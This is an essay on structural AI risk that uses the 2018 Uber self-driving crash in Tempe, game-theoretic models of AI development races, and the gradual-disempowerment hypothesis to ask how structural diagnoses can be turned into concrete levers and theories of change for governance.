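# From diagnosis to action in research on structural AI risk

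## What structural AI risk is and why people doubt it can be acted on

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm that arises mainly from the incentives and conditions under which people make decisions about AI, rather than from one person's malice or one system's malfunction. For example, a company may skimp on safety testing because its rivals are ahead, or a government may feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis because it fears that an enemy's AI has found its missiles. The term comes from AI governance, the field that studies the rules, norms and institutions around AI. A persistent worry is that people who use the term explain convincingly how things could go wrong but leave it unclear who should do what about it.

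### Misuse, accident and structure

Much early discussion of AI risk divided it into misuse and accident. Misuse covers people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice, for instance by spreading realistic fake video to disrupt an election. Accident covers systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm: the person who abused the technology, or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. They argued that the causal chain is often much longer, which gives governments more places to intervene. They therefore offered the structural view as a way to find more options for action,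 although people later doubted that structural risk could be acted on.

Their historical example is the First World War. Europe's railways ran on interlocking timetables, so a government that mobilised had to do it fast and all at once. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn defensive fears into a general war, even though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them.

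The example tests whether the risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. Someone worried about misuse or accidents expects that it would, because stopping the malicious user or making the engineer more careful makes the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from situations where the risk would stay about the same. They compare these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than which event set it off.

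In their account, AI and the structure in which people act can each change the other. Nuclear deterrence, for example, rests on each side's ability to retaliate after being hit. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile launchers, even a defensively minded state might feel pressure to strike first, and the resulting war need not involve AI. They offer this as an illustration and leave its plausibility open. They see similar effects of AI in markets that move towards monopoly because AI favours large firms, and in the loss of privacy as personal data becomes cheaper to collect and sell.

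Existing structures also influence AI. Competition, career incentives and weak institutions shape how people build and deploy AI systems, and they can be important causes of events that look at first like plain accidents.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough to stop, although commentators first blamed its brittle vision software. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

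When they wrote, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had published only a preliminary report. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), the report's stated reason for disabling the brake was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report, published nine months after their article, complicates this account.

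*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her previous positions each time, so it could not predict where she was going. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then held back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the human operator took control. If the braking Uber permitted could no longer prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

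Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off too. The companies explained that this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. In a simulation that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The engineers did disable emergency braking, in two separate systems, but their reasons are less clear. The evidence for career and market pressure comes mostly from Business Insider, whose reporter spoke in 2018 with seven current and former employees and read internal emails. They described leaders who feared cancellation, a planned demonstration ride for the chief executive, bonuses for hitting milestones quickly, and a product document that allowed one "bad experience" per ride at a year-end demonstration.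 Two days after that document was circulated, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off emergency manoeuvres. They said they were doing so for safety, because sudden braking by immature software could itself cause a crash. Business Insider also reported that Uber's leaders, answering an employee's question, played the story down and implied that it was not factual. But Uber conceded in its own safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

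Pressure probably contributed, but nobody has shown that it was decisive. A different decision at Uber is a clearer example. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. Uber then cut this to one. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test vehicles. Investigators concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do.

Different perspectives on the Tempe crash suggest different remedies. Nobody used the car maliciously, so the crash is a poor example of misuse, but Arizona prosecutors still applied the remedy typical of that perspective and punished the culpable individual. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (Shepardson, 2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

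The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. By the one-agent test, then, changing one person's behaviour could have prevented this crash. But the level of risk would have been roughly the same with a different person in that seat. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it checked infrequently. The NTSB also cites a consistent body of research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for failures.

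Someone who sees the crash as an accident will want to repair the machine, and Uber did. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, dropped the one-second delay, and changed the software to allow for people who cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. Uber had these changes in place when it resumed testing nine months later, which is some evidence that the incompatibility with Volvo's system was as much about priorities as engineering.

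A structural remedy changes what people gain by taking the risk. Uber made some of these changes itself. It told Business Insider that it had abolished the milestone bonuses, and it put a second person back in the car. To address pressure from competitors, Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to regulation and legal liability, which apply to every firm, so that a careful firm does not simply fall behind. The NTSB recommended similar measures. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and to evaluate the assessments. It also asked Arizona to vet applications before granting permits.

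Progress outside the company has been much slower. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* marks its recommendation to Uber as closed, but not its two to NHTSA. It still lists the lack of federal risk-management requirements for such testing as a safety issue. In 2026 Bob Latta, the sponsor of a House bill on self-driving cars, told colleagues there was "currently no federal framework for autonomous vehicles", according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*.

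Zwetsloot and Dafoe expected structural intervention to be difficult. Within a country, they wrote, the main obstacle tends to be regulators who lack resources and competence, while between countries there is no overarching authority. They quote Bob Work, a US defence policymaker, who thought the US would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from machine speed, but an adversary could reason the same way.

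### A perspective before a category

The Tempe crash was both an accident and a structural failure, according to the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote. She and her co-author treat structure primarily as a perspective. One can take any risk and look for incentives that make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to cause harm. For example, if a lab releases a language model because its researchers need publications, and a propagandist then uses the model, the harm involves both malice and a structural cause.

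If every risk has a structural side, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural or how much priority "structural risk" deserves. For the same reason, it seems misguided to ask how tractable structural risk is as a whole, meaning how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. A better question, which comes from the post, is how much changing the incentives of the actors involved would reduce a particular risk, compared with the other things one could do. That question can be at least partly answered in the Tempe case, but not for structural risk in general.

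One commenter thought the post was still too generous in calling the crash even partly an accident, since the engineers must have realised that their choice would probably make the cars less safe. In reply, one of the authors largely abandoned the labels, arguing that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and that sorting cases by which is "mostly" to blame adds more confusion than it removes. Another comment proposed the legal scale, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. That scale is finer, but it grades one actor's state of mind and leaves out the pressures on that actor, which a structural account is supposed to add.

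Researchers still use the category. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into those that begin with existing social structures, those that begin with AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. Whittlestone and her co-author accept this sort of usage if writers say they are using it and accept that its borders are vague. The definition at the start has a vague border because it uses the word "mainly". Tempe is near that border. Cases where harm occurs even though nobody is malicious or incompetent are clearer.

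### Gradual disempowerment and the missing plan

The most ambitious case of that kind is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that all three have served human interests tolerably well partly because they needed human labour and thought. As AI becomes the more competitive option, decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose out to competitors who don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little reason to represent its citizens. Losing influence in one area also leads to losing it in another, since companies can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. The authors think the result could be permanent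 and even end in extinction. They propose ways to slow the process, but state that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. The version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, repeats both statements.

This remains a hypothesis, and it is hard to test. The paper proposing it says of our institutions' dependence on people that "we have never seen its absence". If the hypothesis is right, it is much harder to say who could act on gradual disempowerment than who could act on the problems at Tempe. There, the head of the self-driving unit could change the bonuses, a regulator had a mandate, and the governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Some critics go further and argue that risks of this type leave no one able to act at all.

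Three terms help keep that dispute clear. *Descriptive analysis*, such as the railway account of 1914, explains how a risk arises without saying who could do what to reduce it. A *lever* is an action that an identifiable actor could take to change the mechanism producing the risk, as when Uber stopped paying people for speed. An *instrument* is a lever in legal or organisational form, such as a capital requirement for banks, a liability rule, or the compulsory safety reports that the NTSB wanted from companies testing self-driving cars.

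By these definitions, the article that introduced structural AI risk is mostly descriptive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe close with two immediate steps: bring social scientists and historians into AI policy, and spend more time thinking about collective norms and institutions. Both are reasonable requests for an article meant to open up a subject, but neither would change the incentives of a company or a state. The NTSB started from a single road death and named who should do what, though the federal part of that work has lagged. Can research on structural AI risk also move from descriptive analysis to levers and instruments, and for which risks, when the mechanism runs through a whole economy and no single actor controls it?

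## The argument that structural diagnosis leaves no one able to act

The case for answering no starts from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own one-agent test. It has three premises:

1. A risk is structural when it would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently.
2. An intervention needs an agent whose different behaviour lowers the risk.
3. The structure also constrains the people who could change it.

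If all three hold, a correct structural diagnosis yields no lever, because there is nobody whose change of behaviour would help.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough without premise 3 only if "one agent" covers everybody, including legislators and regulators. On that reading, hardly any risk within a country is structural. Arizona's governor, for example, suspended Uber's testing after the crash in Tempe and could have done so before it. If "one agent" covers only the people who are competing with each other, the first two premises allow for somebody outside the competition to act. Premise 3 has to rule that out, so the argument depends mainly on it.

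### Players and rule-setters

Zwetsloot and Dafoe seem to have intended the narrower reading. Their malicious user and careless engineer are both *players*, who choose within rules, prices and penalties that they take as given. A *rule-setter*, such as a legislature or a court, can change these for all the players at once. The same body can be both, as when a government sets rules for its own companies but is a player in its rivalry with other governments.

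This is why they could draw the opposite conclusion from the same starting point, that a longer causal chain offers more points of intervention. Existing attempts to govern AI give this some support. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* compares frameworks such as the EU AI Act and the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration secured from AI companies. The frameworks differ in whom they make responsible for managing risks and in whether they intervene in the data, the model or the whole system. But having many places to intervene doesn't show that intervening at any of them would be enough.

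Premise 2 also leaves out the possibility that several agents change together. In the avalanche analogy from *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, many people might set off the avalanche, so preventing it would require stopping all of them. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, coordinated change is sometimes the only policy that works. But someone still has to organise it, and each participant needs a reason to keep to it.

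### A game with two developers

Suppose two AI developers each choose between working carefully and working fast. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both are fast, each gets 2. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters for the basic problem.

A developer gains 1 by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a fast one, so going fast is the dominant strategy. Both developers therefore go fast and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. If one slows down out of conscience, its payoff falls to 1, its rival's rises to 4, and the rival still puts a rushed system on the market. If one rushed system is enough to cause the harm, the risk barely changes, as premise 1 requires.

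Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on fast developers but catches each one only with probability *p*, so the expected penalty is 2*p*. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

| Developer's choice | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Fast, no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Fast, *p* = 1/4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Fast, *p* = 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Fast, *p* = 3/4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

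Against a careful rival, a developer expects 4 − 2*p* from going fast and 3 from being careful. Against a fast rival, it expects 2 − 2*p* from going fast and 1 from being careful. If *p* is above one half, being careful is better in both cases, so both developers are careful, each gets 3, and neither is penalized. If *p* is below one half, both still go fast, so no one is safer and the possible penalty only lowers their expected payoffs. At *p* = 1/4, each expects 1.5 instead of 2.

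To deter a developer, the penalty times the probability of enforcement has to exceed 1, which is what the developer gains by going fast. A penalty of 4 would need a probability above one quarter. A penalty of 1 would leave developers indifferent even if the regulator caught everyone.

A regulator can change the outcome on its own, because raising *p* from one quarter to three quarters changes both developers' best choice. The one-agent test therefore gives different results for different agents, so "structural" has to mean structural relative to a particular set of players.

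Getting *p* above one half is the hard part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that collective norms and institutions need a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them, and the political means to punish credibly. In the game, the lines determine what counts as fast, while monitoring and the willingness to punish determine *p*. Monitoring may be especially difficult for AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that measuring a system's safety could be extremely hard even for people who understand its technical details. Larger penalties can only partly make up for weak monitoring, since a company can't pay more than it has.

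Enforcement can come from sources other than a regulator. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), an unsafe developer is found out with some probability. Nobody then adopts its product, and its rival takes the whole benefit if it was careful. According to *The Role of Cooperation*, drug companies also profit from being early but don't race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation it offers is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together make companies bear more of the cost of failures. This is decent evidence that competition for speed doesn't by itself leave everyone helpless, although the drug industry has had much longer to develop these institutions.

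### When fast does not dominate

The game above is a prisoner's dilemma, and critics of the no-lever argument can reasonably question whether AI competition is one. *The Role of Cooperation* gives a general condition for when cooperating is rational. Let *q* be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival being careful. In the original game, being careful is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Going fast is worth 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 2*q*. Going fast is therefore worth 1 more whatever *q* is, so trust alone does not make being careful the better choice.

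If a lone fast developer gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid rushed products, going fast is worth 2 + 0.5*q*, and being careful is better when *q* is above two thirds. Neither developer then wants to switch if both are careful or both are fast. This is a trust dilemma, in which it can be enough to convince each side that the other will probably cooperate.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma because racing is so dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds four possible situations, depending on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning is worth, how uncertain the technology is and how much harm a loss of control would do. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If states think the catastrophe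 would be bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, the result can be a trust dilemma, a race, or a leader that pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. The prisoner's dilemma is only one part of the racing case.

This weakens premise 1 for some risks, but it doesn't show that states will pause. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The result also depends on a cost that nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues respond that states' perception of this cost is what matters, and they cite opinion polls and expert statements as signs of rising concern. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. Even a pause that suits both states would need some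 means of verification.

The form of the game also matters for setting penalties. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models teams that can ignore precautions to work *s* times as fast, at the risk of a disaster. The dilemma arises only if the probability of disaster lies between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is between 50% and about 83% for *s* = 2. Above that range, safe behaviour prevails without intervention, and below it, ignoring precautions is better for the teams collectively. These thresholds are high because the model counts only the developers' payoffs, and bystanders would want precautions at much lower probabilities of disaster.

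In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such races. They paired up 338 participants, who chose between Safe and Unsafe development for at least five rounds. Safe development moved a participant forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, but each use raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

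Participants often chose Unsafe, even when the maximum was 90%. The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Unsafe play did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% conditions, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, participants were substantially more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

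If real developers respond to each other in this way, one developer's restraint can have some effect by influencing its rival's next move, which is impossible in the one-shot game. This evidence arguably deserves little weight in AI policy, since the participants were not running companies and the analyses came after the planned ones had failed.

### Whether rule-setters are stuck too

Premise 3 has a counterpart in research on organisations, the "paradox of embedded agency". If institutions form people's aims and habits, how can those people set out to change the institutions? Lok and Willmott (2019), in *Embedded Agency in Institutional Theory*, point out that the scholars who introduced the term considered the contradiction only apparent. People produce structure through what they do every day, so it can change as their practices change. The contradiction looks real if one imagines structure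 as the walls of a room, which people can move within but not leave. Lok and Willmott would rather researchers asked when and how people manage to bring about change.

Delbridge and Edwards (2013), in *Inhabiting Institutions*, give a small example from luxury yacht building. Until the 1970s, shipyards designed yachts in-house, under a naval architect. Then Jon Bannenberg, an independent designer, and his supporters in the industry established a new role for designers who worked for the client. Shipyard employees had less room to do this because their employers' commercial criteria governed their design decisions. Much later, a well-resourced shipyard and some established designers changed the arrangement again. The shipyard commissioned a limited series of yachts itself, which gave its managers more control and the designers a guaranteed income.

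So insiders can change the rules, especially if they have resources and stand to gain from the change. Premise 3 is false as a general claim about human institutions, but it is more convincing about particular rule-setters whose own incentives discourage such changes. *The Role of Cooperation* notes that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national regulation could lead countries to compete for them. A government that enforces its penalty well may then lose developers to one that doesn't. Governments are themselves players in this larger game, and no authority above them sets *p*.

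### The shifted burden

The strongest support for premise 3 comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that using one social system to correct another can shift the burden instead of removing it. Their main example is redistribution. Suppose AI replaces most human labour, and the state taxes AI profits to support people who can no longer earn a living. This addresses the loss of income, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, which gives it economic leverage over them. Their influence over the economy now rests on their influence over the state.

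Addressing one AI risk could worsen another. A state that protects people from harmful AI-driven culture gains power over what they may say and hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the state leaves it more exposed to AI's effects on their culture. Each state also has reasons to replace people with AI. Rival states are doing it, automated administration costs less, and automated officials don't challenge authority out of personal conviction.

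Their historical evidence is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and so has less need to listen to its citizens. This example may understate the danger, since even oil states need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also uses it, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which is a rich country, and it obscures the worry that people can be comfortable and still have little say.

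The shifted burden doesn't establish that rule-setters can't act, because Kulveit and colleagues claim only that such corrections *can* backfire. Moving dependence from employers to the state leaves people worse off only if the state protects them less reliably, which depends on when and how it acts. By Kulveit and colleagues' figures, labour still receives around 60% of US national income, so the US government still has a strong fiscal reason to care about workers. *Token Taxes* concludes that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive. But a later government could repeal the tax, so acting early solves only part of the problem.

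The form of redistribution also matters. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey proposals including cash payments and universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of the capital itself. They expect that either universal basic capital or a basic income funded by taxes on capital could lastingly reduce inequality, provided AI remains aligned with human interests. Owning a share might make citizens less dependent on each year's government budget, but they would still rely on the state to enforce their ownership. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs despite starting the industrial revolution with great wealth.

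A more direct objection is that people will keep their political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) expects the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment to be political, because humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This assumes much of what is in dispute, since Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue while mattering less and less. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is pessimistic even about democracy today, arguing that democratic oversight of private power does nothing to reverse the inequality that power creates. That seems too sweeping as a general claim about what governments can do, given how closely they regulate drugs. They may find it easier to act on a particular hazard than on the overall distribution of power, which is mostly what gradual disempowerment is about.

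### Rule-setters who bound themselves

States have sometimes accepted limits on themselves with no authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. Each might have liked to have such defences, but they threatened the other side's ability to retaliate. By agreeing to limits, two rivals with good reason to distrust each other changed the incentives they faced. The limits lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say only that such agreements worked "at least for a while".

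Companies can also set rules for themselves. *The Role of Cooperation* compares two industries that have done so. The US nuclear industry has the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice, and the chemical industry has the Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. If that explanation is right, self-binding works better when backed by a credible *p*, which companies find easier to arrange than states do.

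A state can also create bodies that expose its own failures, but they may be slow. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes an automated system that raised debts against welfare recipients. The debts were presumed correct, which made the notices practically impossible for poor people to challenge. The paper argues that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints long before the injustice led to a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry. The case fits the shifted-burden argument, since people who depended on the state had little leverage over it and automation removed some of the administrative strain that might have helped them, although the state still had an institution that could investigate it.

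*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes building in such limits beforehand, because states tend to expand their powers in crises and then keep them. Emergency AI systems would expire automatically, and independent boards could revoke their authorisation. These safeguards are sensible for a state that still has reasons to obey its own rules, but they are less reassuring if AI gradually removes those reasons.

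### The version that survives

The original argument fails for risks where someone outside the competition can set and enforce rules, as when two competing companies are under one government that can detect and punish carelessness. In such cases, a diagnosis that everyone is under pressure is incomplete unless it also identifies who could change that pressure.

A weaker argument still holds. For some structural risks, no one has both the ability to reduce the risk alone and a lasting reason to do so. When a risk arises from competition between states, often no state can reduce it alone, since one that restrains itself may only fall behind. Reducing these risks requires agreements, which are possible but fragile. Gradual disempowerment, if the hypothesis is right, also threatens the lasting reason to act, because the process that makes intervention necessary weakens the rule-setters' reasons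 to intervene. This is a reason to act while governments still need their citizens, and anyone proposing a remedy needs to explain why a later government would keep it.

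## Theory of change: connecting a diagnosis to an actor and an action

Anyone who proposes a remedy for a structural risk is claiming that the diagnosis is right, that a particular change would help, and that someone is able and willing to make it. A *theory of change* sets out these claims as a causal chain from a piece of work, through the actions of named actors, to a lower risk.

The term became popular through the evaluation of American anti-poverty programmes. In the early 1990s, foundations were paying for neighbourhood schemes that tackled schooling, health care, housing and jobs together, and it was hard to tell whether the schemes worked. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, a 1995 paper for the Aspen Institute's Roundtable on community initiatives, Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators test the assumptions behind a programme as well as its results.

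Weiss's example is a job-training course for disadvantaged young people, which depends on fifteen "micro-steps". Young people have to hear about the course, sign up, keep attending and learn something useful. Employers then have to hire them, and they have to stay in the job. She thought that failures along the way explained why the benefits of such courses were so small, with employment at best 5 to 10 percent higher among participants. By tracking the steps as well as employment, evaluators can find out where a disappointing course went wrong.

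The course's designers also assume that young people are out of work because they lack skills and good habits. If the main cause is a shortage of entry-level jobs, even excellent teaching won't help much, because the course acts on the wrong part of the problem.

According to Anderson's *Theory of Change as a Tool for Strategic Planning* (2004), the Roundtable added a process in which planners work backwards from the long-term goal and list what has to happen first at each stage. They then have to defend their claims that earlier outcomes lead to later ones, that the list of preconditions is complete, and that their activities will produce the outcomes.

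Working backwards is difficult if the goal is vague. The Wallace Foundation gave twelve organisations $75,000 each to plan ways to improve children's learning outside school, and encouraged them to use theories of change, but the foundation hadn't produced one itself. According to Anderson, neither the foundation nor the Roundtable anticipated how much the foundation's unclear idea of "informal learning" would hamper the grantees.

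### Forecasts, wish lists and logic models

"AI will do most office work by 2040" is a forecast with no action for anyone to take. "Governments should share the gains from AI" loosely names an actor, but it is still only a wish because it leaves out why governments would do this and how it would reduce a particular risk.

A logic model charts a programme's inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. It resembles a theory of change, and *Logic Models vs Theories of Change* (Sharp, 2025) notes that people still use the two terms interchangeably. *Theories of Change and Logic Models* (Clark and Anderson, 2004) explains the difference with the example of an after-school club. A logic model lists the club as an activity and better reading scores as an outcome. A theory of change also explains why the club should improve scores and how much attendance that takes. In the example, scores rise only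 if children attend at least three days a week for at least 60 days and the curriculum focuses on reading.

For AI, a logic model might list a transparency law as the activity and more careful companies as the outcome. A theory of change would also have to explain who reads the disclosures, what they do when they find a problem, and why their response would hurt a company more than rushing helps it.

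People can fill in such a chart without thinking hard about it. In *Theory-Based Evaluation*, Rogers looked back ten years after a 1997 chapter by Weiss and found that evaluators now commonly used programme theory, but often simplistically.

### The chain, link by link

A theory of change for a structural risk needs seven parts. The table applies them to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that states funded by AI profits need their citizens less. The remedy is a hypothetical dividend law that pays every citizen a fixed share of the revenue from AI taxes. The government would then have to tax citizens to spend that money itself.

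| Part | What it has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How the risk arises | AI companies replace workers as the main source of tax, so the government has less reason to serve its citizens |
| Variable | What has to change | The share of revenue the government can spend without first getting it from citizens |
| Decision | What would change it | Passing the dividend law |
| Actor | Who has the authority to decide | The national legislature |
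| Reason to act | Why the actor would decide this and stick to it | Voters fear for their wages, and the state still relies on taxing them. **The chain breaks here** once it no longer does |
| Expected effect | How the risk would fall, and by how much | The government still has to bargain with citizens over money |
| Indicator of failure | What would show that the chain is breaking | The legislature cuts the citizens' share or "borrows" from it |

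Today's legislature has a decent reason to pass the law, but a later one could repeal it, just as it could repeal a tax on AI use. Workers can cost the state revenue by striking or emigrating, whereas people who receive a dividend have nothing comparable to withhold. The law therefore replaces the state's economic dependence on workers with a legal obligation to pay people, which lasts only while somebody has a reason to uphold it.

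This chain needs something to deter a government that no longer relies on its citizens' work from repealing the dividend. Neither better evidence about the mechanism nor a more generous dividend would do that. Putting the dividend in the constitution might delay repeal, but only if officials still obey the courts.

The table also leaves the size of the expected effect blank, as many proposals do. To fill it in, someone would have to estimate how much a government's dependence on people's taxes affects how it treats them, compared with its dependence on them as voters, soldiers and officials. If the other forms of dependence matter more, the law could work as designed and make little difference.

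The indicator of failure is easy to neglect because it doesn't help the plan succeed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a safety-engineering manual, recommends attaching warning signs to a design's assumptions. It describes a chemical company that had classed a catalyst as inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and it was involved in explosions at two of the company's plants. Engineers designing a new plant still assumed that it was inert, and that plant also had a serious accident. The handbook adds that someone must have the job of acting when a failed assumption is detected. For the dividend, that person should probably be outside the government whose behaviour is in question.

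### How confidence shrinks along a chain

The dividend reduces the risk only if five claims are true:

1. The mechanism is real.
2. Revenue that bypasses citizens is what drives it.
3. The law would reduce that revenue.
4. The legislature passes the law.
5. Later legislatures keep it.

If each claim has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Someone who finds every step convincing should still expect this plan to fail about two times in three.

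Each probability should be conditional on the earlier claims being true. For example, a legislature is more likely to pass the law if the mechanism is real and visible. Ignoring these connections makes almost any plan look hopeless once it is split into enough steps.

The calculation also helps researchers decide what to work on. If the chance that later legislatures keep the law is only 0.4, the total falls to 0.16. Raising that chance to 0.8 would double the total to 0.32, whereas becoming certain that the mechanism is real would raise it only to 0.20. Researchers who keep refining the diagnosis may be working to raise a probability that is already fairly high.

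Several routes to the same goal can help a lot if they fail for different reasons. With three independent routes, each with a 0.33 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.67³, or about 0.70. But suppose the three routes are the dividend, a tax on AI use and public ownership of shares in AI companies, and all of them work only if later legislatures leave them in place. If the chance of that is 0.4, and each route has four other steps, each with a 0.8 chance of success and independent of the other routes, the chance that at least one route works is about 0.32. Adding more such routes can't raise it above 0.4.

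Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Leveson and Thomas explain that the blowout preventer on the Macondo oil well, where the Deepwater Horizon disaster happened, had redundant parts that shared a way of failing. They are wary of combined probabilities in general. In one of their cases, a manufacturer had calculated that cells in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. They also point out that people don't fail at random in the way such calculations require. Since most links in a political chain are people's decisions, the numbers are more useful for finding the weakest link than for predicting success.

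### How AI governance researchers describe their own influence

Some AI governance researchers have deliberately left parts of the chain unspecified. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) describes research as producing "assets" that later help somebody make an important decision well. An asset may be a technical solution, a strategic insight, or an adviser whom decision-makers trust.

Dafoe describes a *product model* of research, in which the value lies mainly in written answers to specific questions. This model suits vaccine research, where everyone knows what a useful result would be. For AI governance, he prefers a *field-building model*, in which most of the value comes from increasing the number, expertise and standing of the people who work on the subject. He estimated that roughly 80% of the value came from assets other than the written product, although he thought that aiming for good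 written work might still be the best way to build the field.

Dafoe's main argument is that any blueprint for the international control of AI drafted many years ahead would be "almost guaranteed to fail". He draws an analogy with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, technical details and the personalities involved. Dafoe concludes that the field should have experts ready who can adapt to the circumstances and have access to the people in power.

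The analogy also shows the limits of this approach, because expertise can improve a decision without giving rival governments a reason to agree. Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer were close to power, and Dafoe credits their technical brilliance for the most serious plan, but international control still failed.

The field-building model is also harder to test. If a paper changes no decision, its author can still claim that it trained someone. Weiss's approach would spell out the steps in between: the people trained reach posts where relevant decisions are made, they understand the problem better than whoever would otherwise have had the job, and they decide differently as a result. A funder could check at least the first step within a few years.

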